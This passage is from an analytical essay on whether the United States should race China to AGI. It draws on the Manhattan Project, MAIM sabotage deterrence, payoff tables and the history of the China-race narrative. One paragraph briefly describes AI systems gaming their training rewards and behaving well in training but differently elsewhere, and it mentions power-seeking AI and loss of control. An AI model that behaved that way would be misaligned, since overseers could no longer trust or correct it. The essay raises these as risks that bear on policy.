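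Their essay is partly out of date. They thought the world might take several decades to invest as much in AI as the Manhattan Project cost, about $30 billion in today's money. American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. But there is still no agreed test for AGI, which affects what a country gains by coming first.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody talks about a race for economic output. The usual finish line for AI is a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose AI improves through numbered levels. People who want to race seem to imagine a level at which AI can dominate every weaker system, even one just below it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the winner might instead need a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15. In that case, a country that reached level 30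 while its rival was at 29 would gain very little.

If they are right, racing is less attractive, because Chinese models are only months behind and a crash program would have to greatly widen that gap. The program's leaders would also find it hard to know when to stop, because they might never have an equivalent of the New Mexico test and could always ask for another year.

AI's many uses are still a reason to develop it quickly. In peacetime, a year's delay in building a bomb would have done civilians very little harm, while a year's delay in AI might postpone new medicines and economic growth. Those benefits are a poor reason to develop AI before China does, however, because patients benefit from a medicine whoever discovers it.

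### One project and many companies

Groves ran a single project that Roosevelt could have ended with an order, but nobody has that power over AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries in 2020. They also warn of the "unilateralist's curse," where many developers can each take a dangerous step, so the least cautious one may decide for everybody.

Proof that Germany had no bomb program would have removed the original reason for the Manhattan Project. If Beijing were shown to have no crash program for AGI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be under less pressure, but they would still be competing with each other. Their rivalry weakens the case for a government race, since the companies are hurrying anyway. It also limits how much safety Washington could gain just by not starting one.

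A government might reduce that pressure by merging the competitors. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a US national project that races for control of AI worldwide with today's light regulation. They rate the risk of misuse as low for the national project and high for light regulation. They rate the risks of war and of the world getting stuck with a harmful regime as high for the national project and medium for light regulation. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as high for both.

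Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, and the ratings are only their judgment. Still, their reasons help to separate two proposals that are often combined, centralizing AI development and racing. Centralization accounts for the advantages they list for a national project (better safeguards and fewer people with access to dangerous models), while the drawbacks they list (an arms race and broken international norms) come from racing.

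### Whether a second AI would deter the first

Frisch and Peierls thought the best reply to a German bomb was to threaten to use another. This can work even if the second country is late and has far fewer bombs, because a few can destroy several cities. The Soviet Union got its bomb four years after the United States and could still use it to deter an attack.

A second AI protects its owner differently than a second bomb does. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the protection depends on the size of the gap between the two AIs. A country whose AI stays nearly as good as the leader's is unlikely to lose its power, but one that falls far behind gets little protection from having its own AI.

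The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, so whichever came second in the AI race could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could remove this threat by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defense. Rendall and colleagues also cite James Fearon, a political scientist who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods. Delaney notes that a country can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every missile would probably leave some warheads, perhaps dozens, ready to launch.

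If nuclear deterrence holds, coming second in AI would be much less dangerous than coming second to Hitler in the race for the bomb would have been, because in 1942 nobody had nuclear weapons to deter him. If deterrence fails, the loser may have no defense. Even a mistaken belief that it was about to fail would be dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a country that thinks its weapons are vulnerable to keep them readier to launch and to act on less certain warnings.

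### Sabotage before the AI exists

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Eric Schmidt and two AI executives (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), warns against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The warning relies on another kind of deterrence, which the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before the rival could build an AI capable of dominating it. The attacks might start with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centers. A country that expects this has less reason to try for dominance.

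Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM depends on acting before the dangerous AI exists. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The Allies did something similar when they attacked Germany's supply of heavy water from Norway.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming that the ones before it are true:

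- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

The chance that all three are true is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. These figures are one researcher's guesses. The chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down also matters to anyone considering a crash program, and on the same figures it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent.

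The main objection to MAIM is that nobody can say exactly what would trigger an attack, or reliably detect the trigger when it occurs. Hendrycks has proposed that the trigger be AI systems that do AI research entirely by themselves. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that developers approach this point gradually, so a country could get very close without ever giving its rival a clear reason to act. Foreign spies would have trouble judging how close it was, and a rival that waited for certainty might attack too late.

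Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers can restore a saved copy of a model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. To stop a determined rival, a country might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack.

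Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. American generals have said they might respond to a destructive enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threat. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect fully automated research to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They think the risk of sabotage deters a country whether or not it could identify the attacker.

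MIRI's objection is a convincing reason to doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace for long. But it should not reassure anyone who plans to race, because a frightened rival may attack even if it can only gain time.

### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States might lose, the race might cause a war, and people might lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers but not the third, because a bomb does not act on its own.

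They think a race could lead to war even if nobody attacked a data center. Governments might let AI make more military decisions, including nuclear ones, to save time in a crisis. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a nuclear launch, and they think a weaker state losing ground might want something similar. Both sides might also expect to win a war, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and a country may not know that a secret cyberattack has already weakened it.

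Loss of control could begin with ordinary training. Developers reward an AI for results they can measure, and a capable system may find unintended ways to earn the reward. It may also behave well in training for reasons its developers don't understand, then behave differently in other settings. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

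A race would leave less time to solve these problems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if it doubled the speed of progress, researchers would have half as long to use each model for safety work before a stronger one replaced it. Safety tests would also lose much of their value if nobody was willing to stop when a model failed them.

As people who favor racing argue, slowing AI development may also slow technical safety research, because researchers need powerful models to study. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that many of the dangers also call for laws, treaties and public debate, which don't speed up just because AI development does.

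The Manhattan Project ran one comparable risk, the small chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton's view that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Physicists could calculate that risk, but nobody can yet calculate the risk from superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close race might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control.

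A bomb built in a hurry was still a weapon that its owners could choose not to use, but a country that wins the AI race by building a system it cannot control may suffer as much as the loser. This difference is a strong reason not to rush AI development.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions that people who want a race already make. The first country to build superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. Governments understand this, act fairly rationally and care most about their own survival. Their argument is that a race would then defeat its own purpose:

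1. If superintelligence is decisive, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
2. An AI that could defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it if its developers lost control, and a race makes that more likely.
3. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over other countries.
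4. Each country is therefore better off if both hold back, and will race only if it expects the other to.

So governments should agree to hold back and check that the other side is doing so.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge three reasons a rival might not attack. It might not understand the implications of superintelligence, but then it would not be racing either. It might not know about the project, though they think a project so large is unlikely to stay secret. Or it might hope to win, but then the race would have to be close, leaving no time to spare for safety.

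Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's computing if it seemed harmless. They give less weight to the possibility that a country would understand the danger and still be too afraid of nuclear war to attack. If the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very fast, they think either country might gamble on a limited strike. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. An attack on an AI project is therefore a serious risk of racing, but far from certain.

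The claim about losing control is more convincing. If an AI can defeat any army, losing control of it is clearly a disaster. Such an advantage would also probably require very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop safeguards. Katzke and Futerman do not say how likely a loss of control is, so a reader who thinks it very unlikely can accept the claim and still want to race.

AI poses a danger to democracy that has no close parallel in the 1940s. A president could hardly use an atomic bomb against political opponents at home, but an AI that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would be very useful in a coup. The danger depends on who would control the AI and what could stop them.

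The conclusion about holding back depends on what a country gains by racing alone. In this table, higher numbers are better for the country concerned. The second column comes from Katzke and Futerman, who call the situation a trust dilemma. The last column shows the view of people who want to race, as described by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

| Outcome for one country | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
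|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the rival does, so trust makes no difference. In the trust dilemma, if the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. Holding back is therefore better if q is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent. This fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough.

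In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, the United States is 90 percent sure it can control a superintelligence. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers that as bad as losing control. It would go ahead, accepting a 10 percent risk of disaster to avoid a 20 percent one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. If the dangers of war and a coup raised the risk of going ahead from 10 percent to 40, being more than 60 percent sure would be enough.

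The trap therefore applies only to people who think racing is very dangerous even for a country that races alone, not to those who think superintelligence would be decisive but fairly easy to control.

Katzke and Futerman may also be too hopeful about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI, but satellite photographs can't show whether a data center is training a model or serving customers. They accept that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make an agreement harder to check.

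### When the differences favor racing

Many arguments for racing rest on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI can do most AI research, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, so a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months might be decisive. Amodei and Leavy disagreed in 2026 about a slowdown, but both thought it mattered a great deal which country led.

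If this is right, coming second could be worse with AI than it was with the bomb. The Soviet Union became a nuclear power despite being four years late, but a country four years behind in self-improving AI might never recover. An authoritarian government that won the AI race might also last much longer than Hitler's, which its enemies defeated from outside after 12 years. Hendrycks and colleagues, who oppose a bid for dominance, still think AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government unshakable.

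These are good reasons to want a democratic country to stay ahead, and anyone who finds them convincing should put the harm of coming second well above the 100 units in the worked example. But they are reasons for a crash program only if it would produce a lasting lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies' security was generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, on which only level 5 can stop the best-equipped state attackers. A country that raced ahead with that level of security could lose its lead through theft.

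Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a deal once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits and an American promise not to interfere in its affairs. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might go to war before the American lead was secure, and that a monopoly could also empower a dictator in the United States.

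China would also have to trust the promise. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say in advance that would bind it once it was dominant. He mentions the possibility of building American AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that safeguard, but he doubts that the United States would want to constrain itself so much.

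## How belief in a race keeps itself going

British officials stopped believing in a large German bomb program in the winter of 1943–44, but American officials believed in one for most of another year. Work on the American bomb continued even after that. A race claim can last this long for three reasons. Secrecy keeps the people who could correct the claim from hearing it or speaking up. Interest sustains it when organizations and people's careers benefit from the race. Provocation makes a mistaken claim come true when the rival sees the build-up and joins in. All three can also sustain a race narrative, which is a race claim that people repeat in public until policymakers treat it as settled.

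### Secrecy

In June 1943 a Senate committee investigating waste in war spending asked about a huge construction site at Hanford, Washington, where the Manhattan Project was building its plutonium reactors. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, telephoned the committee's chairman, Harry Truman, and asked him to leave the site alone. Truman agreed at once, and did not learn what the site was for until he became president in April 1945. His committee therefore could not judge whether the project was still needed.

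Groves divided the work so that people knew only what their own jobs required. Most workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford did not know they were making material for a bomb, and few scientists saw any intelligence about Germany. Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb, but when he resigned, he had to hide the reason from his colleagues.

This explains why so few people could argue with Groves and Bush, but not why the two men believed in the German bomb for so long, since they could see the intelligence.

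In a smaller example from AI, Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer takes this account from The New Yorker. Outside specialists on Chinese AI could not challenge the claim because they had not heard it, and the public learned of the official's doubts only from the magazine. But the officials don't seem to have been easy to convince, and OpenAI got its billions from Microsoft and other investors instead.

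President Biden's advisers were also franker in private. Amadori and colleagues quote a January 2025 Axios account, which says the advisers worried about ethics, misinformation and jobs but calculated every move to keep China from winning. Critics could not easily test this reason because officials gave it mainly in background conversations. The belief was hardly secret, though, since the administration openly named China when it restricted chip exports in 2022.

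The claim that China is racing is probably easier to challenge than the same claim about Germany was, because less of the evidence is secret. Much of the evidence against a Chinese crash program comes from published plans, and the scholars who study them can say what they think. But Rendall and colleagues expect a race to increase secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. If the United States started a crash program, it would probably classify some of the evidence that people now use to question whether one is needed.

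### Interest

In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that the Manhattan Project's spending was approaching $2 billion with no assurance of success. If the project failed, he wrote, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". He suggested that outside scientists review it. By then the Alsos mission had found that Germany had no bomb, but the officials in charge still needed a result to justify the spending, and this helped keep the program going.

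In AI, companies that stand to benefit from belief in a race have promoted it. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies used the race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. This method can show who promoted the claim of a race and what they wanted, but not whether governments would have acted differently without it.

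In an earlier essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh compared American talk of a race with how China describes its own AI development. He concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence had been constructed and promoted "almost entirely" by US-associated people and organizations. He thinks the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

Liu also wrote the Transformer article, and Hashim is Transformer's editor, so the article is not independent support for the paper. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly named Open Philanthropy, which also funds the journalism center where Liu works. The foundation has funded people on both sides of this argument. It has also supported RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organizations that appear to have shaped Biden's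 policy of restricting China's access to chips. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

### The race narrative from 2017 to 2025

American fears of losing an AI race to China began with China's 2017 AI plan. The defense contractor Booz Allen and CSIS, a Washington think tank, responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a contest at least as important as the space race. The table shows what came next, according to Transformer's history.

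| Date | Race claim | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Altman told intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project". | Billions in government funding for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. | Lighter regulation after a scandal over users' data |
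| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI, a federal panel, said China's plans and progress should concern all Americans. | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, more research money and tighter export controls |
| 2024 | A website said California's SB 1047 would let China take the lead. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, paid for it. | The defeat of a bill requiring safety tests |
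| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI war". | A five-point plan for winning |
| March 2025 | OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan. | Faster data-center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules |

Some of these people profited from the race. In 2022, Scale AI won a Defense Department deal worth $249 million. Palantir, a software company whose head had warned that either America or its adversaries would own AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

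The 2021 commission also influenced careers. Jason Matheny, who had worked for it, and Tarun Chhabra were among the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022. Chhabra later defended such controls before the Senate on behalf of Anthropic. This could mean careers came to depend on the race, but someone who sincerely feared Chinese AI might have taken the same jobs. Self-interest alone doesn't easily explain the positions of the commission's chairman, Eric Schmidt, either. He had warned about China for years, but in 2025 he opposed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

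SB 1047 shows how hard it is to measure the narrative's effect. The bill would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models before release. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it in September 2024, as the website's sponsors wanted. But he objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. The warning about China may have helped create opposition to the bill, but Newsom's stated reasons don't show that it was the deciding factor.

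By 2025 Republicans and Democrats were both talking about AI as a race. At a Senate hearing that May, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". In July the administration published its AI Action Plan. The government's web page for the plan, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, opens with the statement that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence".

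However, the goal of the race had changed. Biden's officials worried that whoever reached AGI first might dominate permanently, so they tried to deny China chips. The Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. If winning means market share, selling chips to China can count as progress.

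Nvidia, which makes the chips, called export controls misguided and said America wins by sharing its technology, while Anthropic wanted tighter controls. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology companies had earned as much as they could under the controls and were looking for customers abroad. Companies with opposite interests could therefore all talk about winning the race. When people use the race to defend opposite policies, it's worth asking each of them what they mean by winning.

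### The postponed order of 2026

On 21 May 2026 Trump was due to sign an executive order creating a voluntary system for AI companies to submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already flying to Washington, the White House called off the signing, according to Lawfare. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) quotes his explanation that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

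Other accounts give different reasons. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Trump had received calls from Sacks, who had left the White House in March, and from Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies develop AI. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would work like a license and slow down new models, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) says the main reason was Trump's dislike of regulation. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) adds that several chief executives could not attend the signing.

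Nobody outside the White House can say how much each reason mattered. Trump may have worried about China, or he may have disliked the order for other reasons and used China as a good public explanation. A president who wants to reject a rule can cite the race without having to show that the rule would help China.

The narrative stopped the testing plan only briefly. Trump signed an order 12 days later, on 2 June. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models. The maximum testing time had fallen by two-thirds, but this was still the government's first formal request to test models before release.

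In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump refused, mainly because he saw AI as a contest with China, a view that some of them had promoted. OpenAI had told Washington for years that America had to stay ahead of China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies called the companies' worries overblown or self-serving.

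Self-interest alone therefore does not adequately explain why the belief lasts. Some powerful companies still gain from it, and Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg calling in August for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But once officials accept that there is a race, they can keep believing in it after some of the people who promoted it have changed their minds about what to do.

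### Germany did not react, but the Soviet Union did

The Manhattan Project did not provoke Germany into a crash program, because German leaders did not know how large the project was and Heisenberg, their leading physicist, did not think it could succeed in time. In the Farm Hall recordings, Heisenberg recalls that about a year earlier he had heard through the Foreign Office of an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. He was asked whether this was possible and answered no, with complete conviction. The secrecy that stopped Americans from questioning the project also made it less likely to frighten Germany.

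Stalin knew far more. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, worked at Los Alamos from August 1944 and handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Yet the Soviet program stayed small during the war. Its main laboratory, which the physicist Igor Kurchatov set up in Moscow in 1943, had only a few dozen staff at the end of that year, while tens of thousands of Americans were building Oak Ridge and Hanford.

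On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin created a special committee to build a bomb and put Lavrenty Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge. The crash program came to employ several hundred thousand people, mostly miners and construction workers, many of them prisoners. Kurchatov's first reactor started up in December 1946. Soviet scientists had found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in defeated Germany, which Kurchatov thought saved about a year. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

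The timing suggests that a working American bomb influenced Stalin much more than reports of an American project did. Walker likewise finds a comparable Soviet effort hard to imagine without Hiroshima. But the war with Germany had also just ended, which freed workers and materials that Stalin could not have spared in 1943. The Soviet Union might eventually have built a bomb anyway, but the American bomb gave it a reason to hurry, and spies supplied a tested design.

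Fortune (2024) uses the spies at Los Alamos to introduce a warning that American AI laboratories have poor security. The warning comes from Marc Andreessen, a founder of the firm that paid for the website against SB 1047. Better security might keep a rival from copying an American AI, but it would not keep the rival from being provoked, just as Stalin would have known about Hiroshima even without the spy Klaus Fuchs.

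The United States raced against Germany and ended up in an arms race with the Soviet Union, its wartime ally. A crash program for AGI could likewise alarm countries other than the one it was meant to beat. It would also be much harder to hide than the Manhattan Project, because companies advertise their models, satellites can photograph their data centers, and the US government has announced a race for global dominance.

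### Why the bomb outlived the fear of Germany

Nuclear weapons remained long after the German threat had gone. In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, Rendall (2026) asks how societies adopt a technology that could destroy them and then become unable to give it up. He gives two reasons why this happened with the bomb.

People disagreed at the start about how dangerous the atomic bomb was. Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered either. By the time more people recognized the danger, governments had built armed forces and alliances around the weapons. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a new technology is easiest to control when people know least about the harm it will do.

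Many people also think nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent, though such a war would be far worse. The risk in any single year may be low enough to ignore, but it accumulates. As an illustration, if deterrence had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance of failure would be about 10 percent over 10 years (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63 percent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A president who keeps the weapons will probably leave office before anything goes wrong, and later generations bear most of the risk.

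Rendall finds support for this in opinion surveys. Many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. They tended to see it as a distant danger they could do nothing about.

This kind of lock-in can happen without a false belief about a rival, or anyone who profits from such a belief. The United States built the bomb out of fear of Germany, and after 1949 each superpower could point to the other's real weapons as a reason to keep its own. If a mistaken race claim led to a crash program for AGI, correcting the mistake might not end the program.

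Rendall suggests only that AI may follow the same pattern. Superintelligence is often seen as a one-time danger that ends if people learn to control it, while nuclear war remains possible every year. He doubts the difference is so clear, since controlling AI may be a continuing task and a success may not last. Each improvement to a model could bring a large profit and a small extra risk, and a company could always find a reason to make one more.

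### Whether American policy has changed China's

Ó hÉigeartaigh warns that the race narrative could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. If it already is one, we would expect China to have started doing something new, partly because of American policy.

China's ambitions are older than the American controls on advanced chips. State-led investment in its chip industry dates from 2014 and its AI plan from 2017, so neither can have been a response to the sweeping controls of October 2022. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also quotes an order by Xi Jinping, from October 2018, to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". The order is weaker evidence than the plan, because it may have been a response to the United States cutting the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American parts that April.

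The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* reports that in 2021 and 2022 American officials first considered how to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in general. They then concentrated on China, which they feared might misuse AI or reach AGI first, and the October controls followed. The Chinese plan had helped make Americans fear a race, and that fear led to restrictions that gave China a new reason to do without American technology. This is a security dilemma, in which each country's precautions alarm the other.

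*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain. Chinese developers adapted by using chips that complied with the rules, better software and models that needed less computing. Phenomenal World argues that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Even if the controls did spur innovation, companies making better use of scarce chips do not amount to a state crash program for AGI.

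The one direct report that American rhetoric affected the Chinese debate comes from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about a race made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. A race narrative could plausibly strengthen the rival's own supporters of racing in this way. But this is one person's remark, and it doesn't show that any Chinese policy changed.

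Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American controls and Chinese retaliation. It predicts that a cornered China would look for leverage over the United States, possibly around Taiwan. If so, provoking China might lead to a dangerous conflict over chips and territory without starting a Chinese race to AGI.

The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Rendall and colleagues point to its repeated loosening of chip controls, such as its decision to allow H200 sales to China. A government that was certain China would use every chip to reach AGI first would be very unlikely to let it buy better ones. The sales make sense if winning means gaining market share, but they count against the idea that a single fixed belief has controlled American policy since 2017.

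The evidence so far suggests that belief in a race is self-fulfilling only to a limited extent. American export controls gave China more reason to make its own chips and use them efficiently, which it already wanted to do. They have not visibly led to a Chinese crash program for AGI, but one could still come. Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project for years before he responded on a similar scale.

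### Sincere believers

Many people who say China is racing seem to mean it. Transformer accepts that some have legitimate concerns, and Rendall and colleagues think that some probably believe their own story while others may be exaggerating on purpose. Biden's advisers stressed China even more in private than in public, which is good evidence that they were sincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after he published *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The fund gives him a financial interest in AI's growth, but it also suggests that he believes his forecasts about the technology. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers, so it could do well whether or not China is racing.

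A speaker's motives don't show whether a claim is true. The refugee physicists were sincere but wrong about Germany's progress, and a chip company that warns of Chinese competition may know more about it than a professor with no shares. A financial interest is still a good reason to ask for evidence that others can check, such as a budget or an order to pool chips.

The believers could also turn out to be right later. If Beijing began a crash program in 2027, that would not make Altman's claim about 2017 true. Some people would say the warnings had been early, and others that they had helped cause the program. Chinese records of the decision might settle the argument, but outsiders could wait decades to read them, as they did for Weizsäcker's patent application.

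## Scientists who urged a race and what they said later

Several people who urged or worked on a crash program to build the bomb later called it a mistake, but for different reasons. Some regretted having believed in a race that wasn't happening. Others regretted staying after they knew there was no race, or objected to how the government used the weapon. Belfield and Ruhl conflate these views when they write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard both described their involvement as the greatest mistake of their lives. That is roughly true of Einstein, but there is no good evidence that Szilard said it.

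### Einstein and the letter

Einstein stayed involved after signing the letter of August 1939. Early in 1940, when the government was doing very little, Szilard wrote a paper on how to get a chain reaction from uranium and graphite. As leverage, he proposed to publish it unless the government asked him not to and was willing to act. He describes the plan in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), a transcript of taped conversations. Einstein mentioned the paper in a letter that was passed on to Roosevelt, who replied by suggesting another meeting of his uranium committee.

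Einstein never worked on the bomb. The History Reader's *Albert Einstein and the Atomic Bomb* quotes an FBI summary that advised against giving him secret work because of his "radical background". He therefore saw no intelligence about Germany during the war and had no job on the bomb project to resign from.

Einstein regretted the letter. Lipscombe (2019), in *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb*, quotes him telling Newsweek in 1947 that he would "never have lifted a finger" if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. CounterPunch's *Einstein's Atomic Regrets* (2019) attributes a very similar sentence to his 1950 book, *Out of My Later Years*. But nobody could have known this in August 1939, because Germany had not yet decided what to do. His remark is about what he would have done with perfect foresight, so it doesn't show that he had judged the evidence badly.

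Einstein went further in 1954, the year before he died. "I made one great mistake in my life," he told the chemist and peace activist Linus Pauling, meaning that he had signed the letter. According to the Israeli website Madan, Pauling made a note of this outside Einstein's house and later recorded it in his diary. Einstein then added that he had had some justification, which people often leave out. The Jewish Chronicle's *On this day the Einstein-Szilard letter* also mentions that justification, which was the danger that the Germans would make such bombs themselves.

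Near the end of the war, Einstein urged Niels Bohr to get scientists to head off a nuclear arms race, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*. In 1946 he and Szilard founded the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, with Einstein as chairman. The committee tried to teach the public about the dangers of nuclear weapons, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein*.

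### Szilard and the use of the bomb

Szilard was still pressing for speed in January 1944, when he urged Vannevar Bush to hurry the work along, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. He argued that unless someone used atomic weapons in the current war, the public would not understand how destructive they were and would be unwilling to make the sacrifices peace required.

By the spring of 1945 he had changed his mind. He had wanted a bomb to deter a German one, and now that Germany was losing, "it was not clear what we were working for". In his account of that spring, he emphasizes Germany's defeat and doesn't mention learning that the German project had been small all along.

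Szilard wrote a memorandum to President Roosevelt that warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union and suggested delaying the use of the bomb. Einstein gave him a letter of introduction, although secrecy prevented Szilard from telling him what he was worried about. Eleanor Roosevelt agreed to see Szilard on 8 May, but the president died on 12 April. Szilard then looked for a colleague from Kansas City, where President Truman had connections, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's staff sent him to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state.

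The meeting went badly. Szilard said that using the bomb on Japan might soon make the Soviet Union an atomic power. Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, there was no uranium in Russia. He also thought that Congress would want to see something for its $2 billion, and that a show of American strength might make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. On the way back to the station, Szilard thought that if he had been born in America and gone into politics, and Byrnes had been born in Hungary and studied physics, there would probably have been no atomic bomb. This is about as close as he comes to regretting his own part in his account of those months.

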